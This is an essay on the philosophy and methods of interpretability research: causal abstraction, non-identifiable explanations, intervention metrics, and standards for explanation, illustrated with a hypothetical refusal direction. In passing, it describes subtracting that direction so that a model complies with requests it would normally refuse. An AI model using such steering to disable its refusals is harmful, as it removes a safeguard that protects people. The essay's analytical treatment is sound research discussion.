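Geiger and colleagues first present the principle as a necessary condition, but later say they are inclined to treat it as sufficient too. They test this on a difficult case, a system with two internal variables. D₁ records whether the first pair of objects match. D₂ is the final answer, computed from all four objects at once. The output copies D₂, and nothing uses D₁.

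The algorithm is an abstraction of this system, even though the system never compares the result for one pair with the result for the other. To translate between them, let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be "yes" whenever D₁ and D₂ are the same. Then B₂ is "yes" exactly when the second pair match, and the output is "yes" exactly when B₁ and B₂ agree. But this translation makes interventions complicated. To set B₁, a researcher has to fix D₁ and also replace the rule for D₂ with one that depends only on the second pair.

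Geiger and colleagues don't discuss production, but this case bears on whether their theory needs it. In an ordinary run, D₁ does nothing to bring about the answer, so an explanation that gives B₁ a role is wrong about how the answer came about. We can see this without appealing to production, because changing only D₁ leaves the answer the same. The wrong explanation can count as correct because we are free to redescribe the system, and someone who relies only on difference-making could limit that freedom.

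A harder case for them is a network that copies x, y and z into three neurons and has an output neuron that adds all three in one step. We can assign the neurons that hold x and y to S and translate their values by adding them. If we set those neurons to a and b, the network outputs a + b + z. Setting S to a + b in H gives the same output. So H passes every test, with no change of variables, although no neuron adds x and y before z. The account that adds y and z first also passes.

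Either account works for predicting how the output would change, but both describe a single run as including a step that the network's neurons don't take. The chip that runs the network does add two of the numbers before adding the third, but the software decides the order. A theory of production would at least imply that the intermediate sum isn't a separate event at the level of neurons. Causal abstraction doesn't imply this, and whether that is a defect depends on whether we want the history of an output or an account of what the network can do.

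### Any algorithm on any network

If any translation is allowed, the condition excludes almost nothing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The assumptions are:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always give different activations at every layer.
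- At every layer, some activation vector would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and has enough layers, to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

None of these assumptions is very demanding. Sutter and colleagues show that the assumption about different inputs almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. They concede that the assumption about outputs can fail in theory, but say language models seem able to produce all of their outputs in practice.

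The example of adding three numbers shows how this can happen. Different inputs give different activations, so the activations at a layer identify the input. A flexible enough map could encode the entire source input in the dimensions assigned to S and the entire base input in the remaining dimensions. After a swap, the two codes come from different inputs, which never happens in an ordinary run, so the map can turn the combination into any activation vector, including one that makes the network output 12. When the source and the base are the same, the swap changes nothing, and the network gives the right answer because it solves the task. The map therefore passes every test even if the network never computes x + y.

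Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be found in practice. They compared using the neurons as they are, a rotation, and a non-linear map computed by a separate reversible neural network. They used a three-layer network that solved the hierarchical equality task more than 99% of the time. With rotations, the scores for the obvious algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, as in the earlier study by Geiger's group. With non-linear maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. So the apparent location of the network's variables depended on the kind of map.

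They also tried networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The most complex map still scored over 80%.

The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. The algorithm's one internal variable recorded whether the two names came in the same order or the opposite order the second time. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with all the models, and the score was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. A model with random weights can't identify the indirect object, so the fitted map must have supplied most of the computation.

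The proof shows only that a map exists, not that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples or that it will work on new inputs. In the equality task, another algorithm, which copies the first object and does everything else in one step, scored about 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the map didn't have enough capacity. If so, the score depends partly on how powerful a map the researcher can use, which makes a high score harder to interpret.

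### Many explanations of one small network

Even without flexible maps, many explanations can fit one network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether the field's own standards single out one explanation, a property they call identifiability. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. We can build XOR from simpler logical operations in several ways. For example, we can check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1, or we can check for each input whether it alone is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, which they did in two ways.

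In one search, the researchers first tried removing every possible combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then counted the ways to label each circuit's neurons as logical operations consistent with the neurons' activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

In the other search, the researchers started with only two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's variables with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They found 159 such alignments, including at least one for each algorithm.

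Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons each to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment. When a network had to compute several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, but adding operations beyond about four did not reduce it further.

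Méloux and Portet's group also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of them.

These numbers probably make the disagreement between explanations look larger than it is. The researchers count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Some of these may differ only in whether they include a redundant neuron, and someone who wanted to know which algorithm the network used wouldn't regard them as rivals. But the finding that two different algorithms can both score 100% doesn't depend on how we count. This can happen when a network does several things at once, like the one that adds three copied numbers in one step, because accounts that put those things in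 different orders can all fit it.

The researchers also leave open whether large language models are like this. Networks trained on a single logical operation have spare capacity, and a model that has to do many things may have less. However, they point out that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models has to show why.

### Limiting the map

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues' own experiments give this some support. For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the scores of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only once training was complete. Non-linear maps with eight layers scored almost perfectly from the start. So linear maps met a minimum requirement for a test, which is to distinguish a model that can do the task from one that can't.

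There is also reason to expect linear maps to find what a network uses, because neurons take weighted sums of their inputs, so later layers can easily read information that lies along a direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly.

But that could be because researchers have mostly looked for linear ones. Researchers trained some small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's size, so two occurrences of the same symbol were stored along the same line. A search restricted to linear maps would miss this. Sutter and colleagues call the choice of which maps to allow a dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss what the network does, and if we allow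 any map, we will find whatever we look for. They see no principled way to choose a level of complexity in between.

Researchers had the same argument about probes. A powerful probe can memorise the property it is supposed to detect, and they never agreed on how powerful a probe should be. Some of the remedies also apply to maps. For example, a researcher can fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights and report both scores. If the map scores nearly as well on the random network, a high score on the trained network is not evidence about what training produced. This comparison wouldn't show that a map is right, but it would have revealed the problem with the 100% scores.

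Geiger and colleagues' preferred reply is that a good explanation should help us predict what a system will do in new situations. Suppose a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces, and we think she does it by comparing the pairs. If she can also tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down, we should expect her to solve the task with arrows. If she fails, we were wrong about what she had learned. Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Jing Huang and others in which linear maps helped to predict how language models would behave on modified versions of a task. In one task, the model had to say whether a price lay between two others, and the researchers changed the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

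This is a better answer than simply stipulating a restriction on the map, because it gives a reason for the restriction. A map that only encodes which input is which cannot handle inputs it has never seen. But the new inputs have to differ in kind from the training inputs. Sutter and colleagues measured their scores on examples held back from training, and the maps for random networks still scored 100%, because the new sentences were built in the same way as the old ones.

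Geiger and colleagues also say that an explanation generalises if it uses vehicles that are "native to how the system works", but it is not obvious what makes a vehicle native. One answer is that later parts of the network use it in ordinary runs, which is close to what someone who cares about production would want to know. Another is that interventions on it have the predicted effects over a wide range of inputs, which requires only difference-making. The system in which nothing uses D₁ fails on both answers, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

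Geiger and colleagues accept the permissive result for a single well-defined set of inputs. They even see some good in it, because the proof provides a recipe for controlling the network through the algorithm's variables, and on Woodward's view a good explanation gives us this kind of control. They add that people may be reluctant to accept an explanation if the recipe is too complicated to carry out.

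Méloux and Portet's group consider a similar response to the XOR results, that having many explanations may not matter if we want them only for prediction and control. Physicists describe the motion of the planets with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different quantities but make the same predictions. The comparison is fair if the rival explanations of a network make the same predictions about every intervention. But some of the explanations they counted agree only about the interventions the researchers tested, and those that locate an algorithm in different parts of the network imply different choices of which neurons to change.

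If we do want a single explanation, the researchers doubt that choosing the simplest one is enough, because they don't think one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. They would rather require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out.

### Better tests and comparisons

The 2026 benchmark by Méloux and colleagues applies this requirement through a score called Causal Abstraction Error, which measures how far the results of matching interventions differ. Unlike interchange intervention accuracy, it can compare internal variables as well as outputs, and it also tests the effect of changing the parts that the explanation ignores. In six experiments with deliberately subtle errors, the new score detected all six errors, while interchange intervention accuracy detected only two. Versions of the new score that left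 the ignored parts unchanged missed two.

For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to expose a wrong explanation. But if an explanation is wrong for only about 1% of interventions, it takes about 300 random ones to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Méloux and colleagues confirmed that rarer errors take more interventions to find, using transformers compiled from known algorithms. They also acknowledge that the score evaluates a map someone has already supplied, so a contrived map could still pass if it is complex enough.

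Even a good score needs a statement of how certain it is. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that researchers usually report a single number, although they may have watched the results come in, stopped when these looked good, or gone looking for failures. Asiaee treats the score as an average over a stated set of inputs and a stated way of choosing interventions. For any score between 0 and 1, a standard formula gives the number of random tests needed to be 95% confident that the true average is within ε of the measured one:

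n ≥ ln(40) / (2ε²)

Estimating the average to within five percentage points takes 738 tests, and to within one point about 18,400. These numbers hold only if we fix the number of tests in advance. Asiaee also gives intervals that remain valid however often a researcher checks the results. Another method tests likely failures more often, then reweights the results so that the average still refers to the original set of interventions. A more efficient version reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30. When Asiaee applied these methods to GPT-2 small's circuit for names and to networks that recognise handwritten digits, some apparent differences between interpretability methods were not statistically supported.

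The score also depends on how we choose the interventions. If we swap each of H's variables with probability 0.1, most tests change very little, and an explanation can score well even though it fails when we swap half of them at once. Asiaee treats success under each way of choosing interventions as a separate claim and asks researchers to state which one they are making. This removes one source of confusion, but the guarantee covers only the score, so a non-linear map that scores 100% on a random network would also be certified with high confidence.

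Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an explanation without specifying an algorithm for either. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To compare two networks, they change parts of one that don't belong to its circuit for the task, which should give a variant with the same explanation. They then check whether the original's activations are more similar to the variant's than to the other network's, counting two sets of activations as similar if a linear map can turn one into the other. The variant should be more similar about half the time if the two networks share an explanation, and nearly always if they don't. The score runs from 0 for different explanations to 1 for equivalent ones.

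The researchers first tried this on transformers they had built to detect whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four designs sorted the list and two counted duplicates, and each had 100 variants. Variants of the same design scored high with one another. Different sorting designs scored 0.43 with one another on average, and sorting designs scored only 0.01 with counting designs. On indirect object identification, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.73 and 0.92 within their own families but 0.13 with each other, which agrees with earlier findings of different circuits in the two families. If this holds up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion parameters.

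The method has the same weak points as the methods it is meant to avoid. It depends on identifying the circuit correctly, since changing a part that matters would give a variant with a different explanation. It also measures similarity with linear maps, so it would probably treat two networks that carried out the same algorithm as different if one stored its variables non-linearly. Two of the Pythia models also each scored higher than expected with one of the GPT-2 models, which Sun and Toneva can't yet explain.

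## What turns a causal claim into an explanation of model behaviour

Suppose researchers find a direction in a language model's residual stream that affects whether the model refuses requests. When they add the direction, the model turns down harmless requests, and when they subtract it, the model complies with requests it would normally refuse. The effect grows steadily with steering strength and appears on every kind of prompt they try. But nobody knows which heads and neurons write to the direction in ordinary runs, or what the later layers do with it.

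These researchers have a well-tested causal claim. Whether that claim also explains the model's refusals depends on what we require of an explanation. Philosophers of neuroscience were arguing about similar cases before modern language models existed.

### Predicting without showing the parts

A model of the brain can predict behaviour well without describing anything inside the brain. David Kaplan and Carl Craver call this a phenomenal model. It describes a mechanism's inputs, its outputs and what modifies the relation between them, but none of the relevant causes in between. In 2011 they proposed that a model explains how a system works only if its variables map onto components of the mechanism. Philosophers call this the 3M requirement, for "model-to-mechanism mapping". An explanation that doesn't meet it may be no better than saying that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive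 virtue", which only means that it makes people sleep. "The model refused because its refusal direction was active" might be an explanation of this kind.

Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, defend the requirement against James Woodward and Michael Rescorla, who think it excludes too much. Rescorla's example is a theory of vision on which we estimate an object's colour or shape by combining the light that reaches our eyes with probabilities based on past experience. We can use the theory to work out what someone would have seen in different light, or with a different past, without knowing anything about her neurons. Woodward and Rescorla think that answering such "what if things had been different?" questions is enough. Rescorla compares the theory to the ideal gas law,

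pV = nRT

which relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature. The law doesn't mention molecules, and scientists still use it in explanations.

Siegel and Craver reply that we have to ask what the law is meant to explain. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops. The gas law helps explain why the balloon popped, because it relates the heating to the expansion and lets us calculate how much less the balloon would have expanded with less heating. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, the law only restates the fact more exactly. In Salmon's terms, the popping calls for an etiological explanation, and Siegel and Craver accept Woodward's theory for those. The 3M requirement applies only to constitutive explanations, such as one that describes the gas's molecules.

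This answers most of the objection, but some critics have a different one. Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, reports that the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta took Kaplan and Craver to mean that more detail always makes a model more explanatory. Chirimuuta's counterexamples are theories that explain an arrangement of neurons by showing that it is an efficient way to do some computation, whatever the underlying mechanism. Similarly, one can explain superposition without mentioning any particular head or neuron, by noting that it would let a network store more features than it has dimensions. Kaplan and Craver replied that only relevant details count, and that theories like these are mechanistic explanations that leave a lot out. Siegel and Craver add that a model needs to describe only some of the mechanism to meet the requirement.

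On this view, if a run steered with the refusal direction ends in a refusal and an otherwise identical unsteered run doesn't, the added vector explains the difference. The direction also helps to explain an ordinary refusal if it was active in that run and the model would have complied had it been weaker. But we can't find out why adding the direction makes the model refuse by running more steering experiments, just as Anna can't find out why gases expand by heating more balloons.

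The direction is more informative than a dormitive virtue, because researchers can measure it without looking at whether the model refused, and they know a layer at which changing it affects refusals. But this isn't enough to show that the direction belongs to the mechanism of ordinary refusals. Siegel and Craver describe three results that could all occur even if a brain region were irrelevant to memory. The region might become active when someone remembers something because it receives signals from the part that does the remembering. Removing it might destroy the ability because the tissue next to it swells. Stimulating it might bring back memories because the stimulation spreads to its neighbours. These experiments correspond closely to recording, ablation and steering in neural networks. Woodward could reply that the swelling and the spreading violate his conditions on interventions,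 because they affect memory by routes that avoid the region. Siegel and Craver claim only that a theory made for causes and effects needs further work before it applies to wholes and their parts, not that such problems are insoluble.

### How it could work and how it does

An explanation can describe parts in detail and still be wrong about them. Philosophers call an account "how-possibly" if the parts it describes would give rise to the behaviour, and "how-actually" if they really do. For example, a drawing of a spring and gears shows how a clock could keep time. If a particular clock runs on a battery and a quartz crystal, the drawing doesn't explain how that clock keeps time, even if it predicts the position of the hands perfectly.

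Woodward thinks that certain artificial networks, in which neurons feed back into one another, can help to explain how people recover a whole memory from part of it. Siegel and Craver agree, provided the brain is organised in the same way, even if the model omits most details. But if the parts of the model correspond to nothing in the brain, they regard it as a phenomenal model, which describes memory recall without explaining it.

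How-possibly accounts are easy to construct in interpretability because there are usually several ways to compute the same thing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, mention two teams that analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task. Both explanations appeared valid, but their mechanisms were inconsistent with each other.

We can also invent a mechanism for the refusal direction. Perhaps some attention heads detect dangerous topics and write to the direction, and later neurons read it and raise the scores of words like "sorry". This mechanism would produce all of the steering results, but so would one in which ordinary refusals take a different route and the steering vector happens to affect a later part of it. To find out which is true, researchers would have to trace what writes to the direction and what reads from it when the model refuses without steering.

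A how-actually account can list the variables on which the refusal really depended without describing how one produced the next. Machamer, Darden and Craver would want an activity at every step, such as a particular attention head copying information from the dangerous word to the end of the prompt.

People also disagree about what an explanation is. Hochstein describes an "ontic" view, on which the explanation is the mechanism itself, so a cut brake line explains a car crash whether or not anyone finds it. On the "epistemic" view, an explanation is something people give in answer to a question. The refusals, whose mechanism nobody has found, therefore already have an explanation on the ontic view but not on the epistemic one. This disagreement doesn't affect what the researchers should do next, since both sides think a good description has to get the mechanism right.

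### One cause behind a pattern

Even if the direction turns out to be active in ordinary refusals, it might be involved in only some of them. A more demanding standard requires one internal cause behind the whole pattern. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding 2025) takes this standard from the philosopher Martin Davies, who in 1990 set out when a system has tacit knowledge of a rule. Tacit knowledge is meant to be more than behaving as the rule says, but less than storing the rule explicitly, as a database does. Behaviour alone doesn't settle which rule a system knows. The behaviour of a network that tells cats from dogs might fit both the rule that animals with pointy ears are cats and the rule that animals with slitted pupils are.

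Davies has three conditions:

1. Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs stand for something.
2. Causal systematicity: when several inputs lead to their outputs according to a common pattern, a single component of the system, the "causal common factor", is responsible for all of them.
3. Syntactic structure: those inputs share some property that engages this component.

Budding illustrates the second condition with prompts about the Eiffel Tower. One network might answer "Paris" to all of them through a single component, while another has memorised the answer to each prompt separately. They behave identically, but we can distinguish them by intervening. Changing the shared component changes every answer about the Eiffel Tower and leaves other answers alone, whereas changing one memorised link changes only one answer.

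Davies thought that networks whose representations are spread over many neurons fail the third condition. The activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no single pattern engages the same component each time. Budding replies that the patterns needn't be identical, as long as inputs with similar meanings have nearby vectors that lead to similar processing. This seems a reasonable revision of the condition. Budding attributes this closeness mostly to the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, but in a standard transformer this layer gives a token the same vector in every sentence. Much of the similarity between the vectors for paraphrases must therefore come from later layers.

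Budding's evidence for the second condition comes from the fact-editing experiments by Meng and colleagues. Their edits mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin gave directions to it that passed the Brandenburg Gate. Budding calls the evidence preliminary because the edits sometimes failed to generalise or changed unrelated answers, the model was an early one, and the common factor might be spread over several layers. Hase and colleagues also found that edits elsewhere in the network can work, so the original method may not have found the component that the network uses.

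Steering works on every kind of prompt, but this does not show that the refusal direction is a common factor, because adding the same vector to every run gives the runs a common cause even if they didn't have one before. Suppose a network had memorised each of its refusals separately. Raising the scores of the words that begin a refusal would still make it refuse everything, and lowering them far enough would make it refuse nothing. A better test would take prompts that the model refuses, set the activation along the refusal direction to its value on similar prompts that the model answers, and leave everything else alone. If the direction is the common factor, all kinds of refusal should stop, and the model's other behaviour should stay the same.

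Passing this test wouldn't show that the direction helps to produce refusals. For example, the features for familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku could be the common factor behind all the model's answers about famous people, although they seem to matter only by double prevention. So the standard requires more than successful steering, but a feature can meet it without helping to produce the behaviour.

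### Explanatory virtues

Scientists often have to choose between explanations that all fit the evidence, and the qualities that help them choose are called virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect these from several traditions in the philosophy of science and apply them to interpretability. They hold that, other things being equal, an explanation with more of the virtues is more likely to be true. Before explanations are compared, though, each must meet the four conditions for validity from their earlier paper, which include identifying a continuous causal chain from cause to phenomenon.

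Some of the virtues concern how well an explanation E fits the data. Accuracy is the probability that E gives to the data the researchers had when they proposed it, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data that they didn't have. Co-explanation is the advantage of explaining several observations together. For two observations x₁ and x₂ it is

log [ P(x₁, x₂ | E) / ( P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) ) ]

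Suppose the model refuses two requests, and each refusal has probability 1/2 under explanation E. If the refusals are independent under E, the probability of both is 1/4 and co-explanation is zero. If E attributes them to one cause, so that they happen together or not at all, the probability of both is 1/2 and co-explanation is log 2. An account that traces many kinds of refusal to one direction would score well on co-explanation.

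Others concern the explanation itself. It should be simple, consistent and falsifiable, and it should appeal to general laws about neural networks where there are any. It should also be hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks we should distrust explanations that we can easily adjust to fit whatever happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

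log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) measures how complex E is. Suppose the refusal direction fails on questions about cooking, and someone adds an exception that takes ten bits to state. If we measure both terms in bits, the exception is worth adding only if it makes the data more than 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable. This is a sensible penalty for excuses. But an explanation can meet the definition even if many small edits would make it only slightly worse, which isn't what Deutsch had in mind.

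Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations. They rate clustering a model's inputs as poor on causal explanation, sparse autoencoders as moderately good, and circuits as good, but they fault circuit research for treating each task separately and for lacking general laws. Of the four interpretability methods they rate, they are most optimistic about compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. The better the explanation, the higher the guarantee for a given amount of computation. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

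The refusal direction could do very well on some of the virtues, since "the more of this direction, the more likely a refusal" is short, easy to falsify and, in our example, correct about every kind of prompt the researchers tried. But it isn't valid by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions, because nobody can describe the chain of causes from the prompt to the refusal. Their standard is therefore stricter than a list of virtues might suggest. It also has no rule for weighing simplicity against accuracy, and they concede that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure simplicity.

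### Beating the alternatives

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested a huge number of locations without correcting for those that would pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a more serious form of the same problem, since many of its methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

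The proposed remedy is to compare a result with what the same method finds in systems that lack the mechanism in question. If a researcher tries B such systems, the estimated probability of doing this well without the mechanism is

p = (1 + number of these systems that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 comparisons, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

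The researchers tried this on probes for BERT, an older language model from Google. The probes predicted from the activations whether a film review was positive, and at every layer they did much better than guessing. But they were not significantly better at any layer than probes trained on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, were significantly better only at the middle layers. The other layers may still carry the information, since much of it is already present in the word vectors and survives random processing.

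In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The vectors for the place names already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers increased it slightly, and the difference was clear by the last layers. Comparing trained layers with random ones gives better evidence that the trained layers contribute something than comparing the probes with guessing would, but the contribution is much smaller than the 45% suggests.

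The comparison has to suit the claim. A version of our model with random weights would write nonsense with or without steering, so steering along the refusal direction would easily have a larger effect on refusals in our model. It would be more useful to compare the direction with random directions of the same length, or with directions found by the same method after shuffling which prompts the model had refused. Our direction works reliably enough that it would probably have a larger effect than these. But a significant result would only be evidence that steering along this direction has an unusual effect. We haven't tested whether ordinary refusals depend on it.

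The broader proposal is to treat an explanation as a simplified model that should answer questions about the network correctly. Researchers choose a set of questions (including some about interventions), a class of possible explanations and a measure of error. The best explanation is the one in that class with the lowest average error. For example, suppose a network copies its input X to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. An explanation that mentions only A passes a common test, because removing B leaves the output the same. An explanation that mentions only B passes for the same reason, and the two are equally simple. But if X is 0 and we set A to 1, the network outputs 1, while the B-only explanation predicts 0. The A-only explanation makes the same mistake when we set B to 1 instead. Only the explanation with both neurons gets every such question right.

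Realists might object that a network carries out one particular algorithm, and that explaining the network means finding that algorithm, not the best approximation in a class that someone chose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't deny that such an algorithm exists, but replies that realists also need evidence that singles it out, which current methods often don't provide. This is a good reply to anyone who claims to have found the algorithm. But the paper's standard, like causal abstraction, can't distinguish between two explanations that answer every question equally well, even if one describes a step that never took place.

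### Standards that depend on the purpose

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also holds that a network has no single correct explanation, because people want explanations for different purposes. But once researchers have chosen their questions, the class of explanations and the measure of error, it is an objective matter which explanation is best. This view is attractive because it explains why some people find the refusal direction a good enough explanation and others don't.

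If we only want to predict refusals, we can use a direction along which activation is high whenever the model is about to refuse, even if the direction has no effect on the output. To control refusals, we need steering that works reliably on the prompts the model will receive, but we don't need to know how it works.

Repairing a model also requires knowing what happens on ordinary runs and which parts write to the refusal direction. Suppose the model refuses to help students with ordinary chemistry homework. Turning the direction down might fix this, but it would also make the model more willing to help someone make a weapon. To fix only the mistake, we would probably have to find what raises activation along the direction on homework questions, such as an attention head that reacts to the names of chemicals.

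Assigning responsibility requires different information. Suppose someone asks for urgent medical information, the model refuses, and she comes to harm. We need to know whether the refusal came from the developer's training, from instructions that another company put in the prompt, or from the way she phrased the question. The direction might have been active in all three cases, so knowing that it was active doesn't help much. We might also blame the developer for not testing such requests. A missing test can't produce anything in Hall's sense, just as the gardener didn't produce the flowers' death, so a standard that accepted only producers would leave out some of what we need to know.

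A problem with this view is that something can be useful without being an explanation. A falling barometer helps us predict a storm but doesn't explain it, and a pragmatist who accepts prediction as a legitimate purpose has to say why it doesn't. The best answer is probably that our purposes determine which question we are asking, but not which answers to it are correct. The barometer helps answer "Will there be a storm?" but not "Why was there a storm?" Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly count usefulness on practical tasks as a kind of fruitfulness, which makes it evidence that an explanation is true, not a substitute for truth.

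Researchers could also choose a purpose to suit the explanation they already have. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that its framework can't prevent this and asks researchers to report their choices, so that readers can see, for example, that they considered only a short list of candidates. It also says that a spurious explanation can still score well on a practical benchmark that has no comparison and no estimate of uncertainty.

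In *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi (2026) argues that requests for explanation have correct answers. He sorts these requests into questions about data, about a model and about a particular decision, and argues that the true causal model of the relevant system is both necessary and sufficient to answer all of them. On this view, researchers disagree so much because they have mostly failed to look for that causal model. Some of these questions aren't about the network. Someone who asks why most successful job applicants are male, for example, may need a causal model of the world.

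However, Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches what the true causal model predicts, so the result is close to true by definition. It also doesn't help much with questions about how a network works, because we already have a true causal model of the network in its program and weights. Karimi grants that people can't follow billions of variables and need a simpler model that groups them. We then have to decide which details to leave out, and that depends on what we want to know.

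The table gives each standard's verdict on the refusal direction.

| Standard | Does it require production? | Does the refusal direction explain the refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| Woodward and Rescorla: answering "what if things had been different?" | No | Yes for steered runs. Yes for an ordinary refusal only if the direction was active and the refusal depended on it. |
| Kaplan and Craver, as Siegel and Craver defend them: a constitutive explanation must describe some of the mechanism | No, since they use Woodward's account of causes | It can help to explain a single refusal, but not why the direction has its effect. |
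| Machamer and colleagues: an activity at every step | Yes | No, until someone finds what writes to the direction, what reads from it and what those parts do. |
| Budding, after Davies: one common cause behind the pattern | No | Not shown. Researchers would have to test whether all kinds of ordinary refusal depend on it. |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi: validity first, then explanatory virtues | Yes, if we take "continuous causal chain" literally | No, although it may be simple and fruitful. |
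| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*: fewer errors than the alternatives on a stated range of questions | No | Probably yes for questions about steering. Unknown for questions about ordinary runs. |
| Purpose-relative | Depends on the purpose | Enough for control, and for prediction if it is also active before ordinary refusals. Not enough for repair or for assigning responsibility. |
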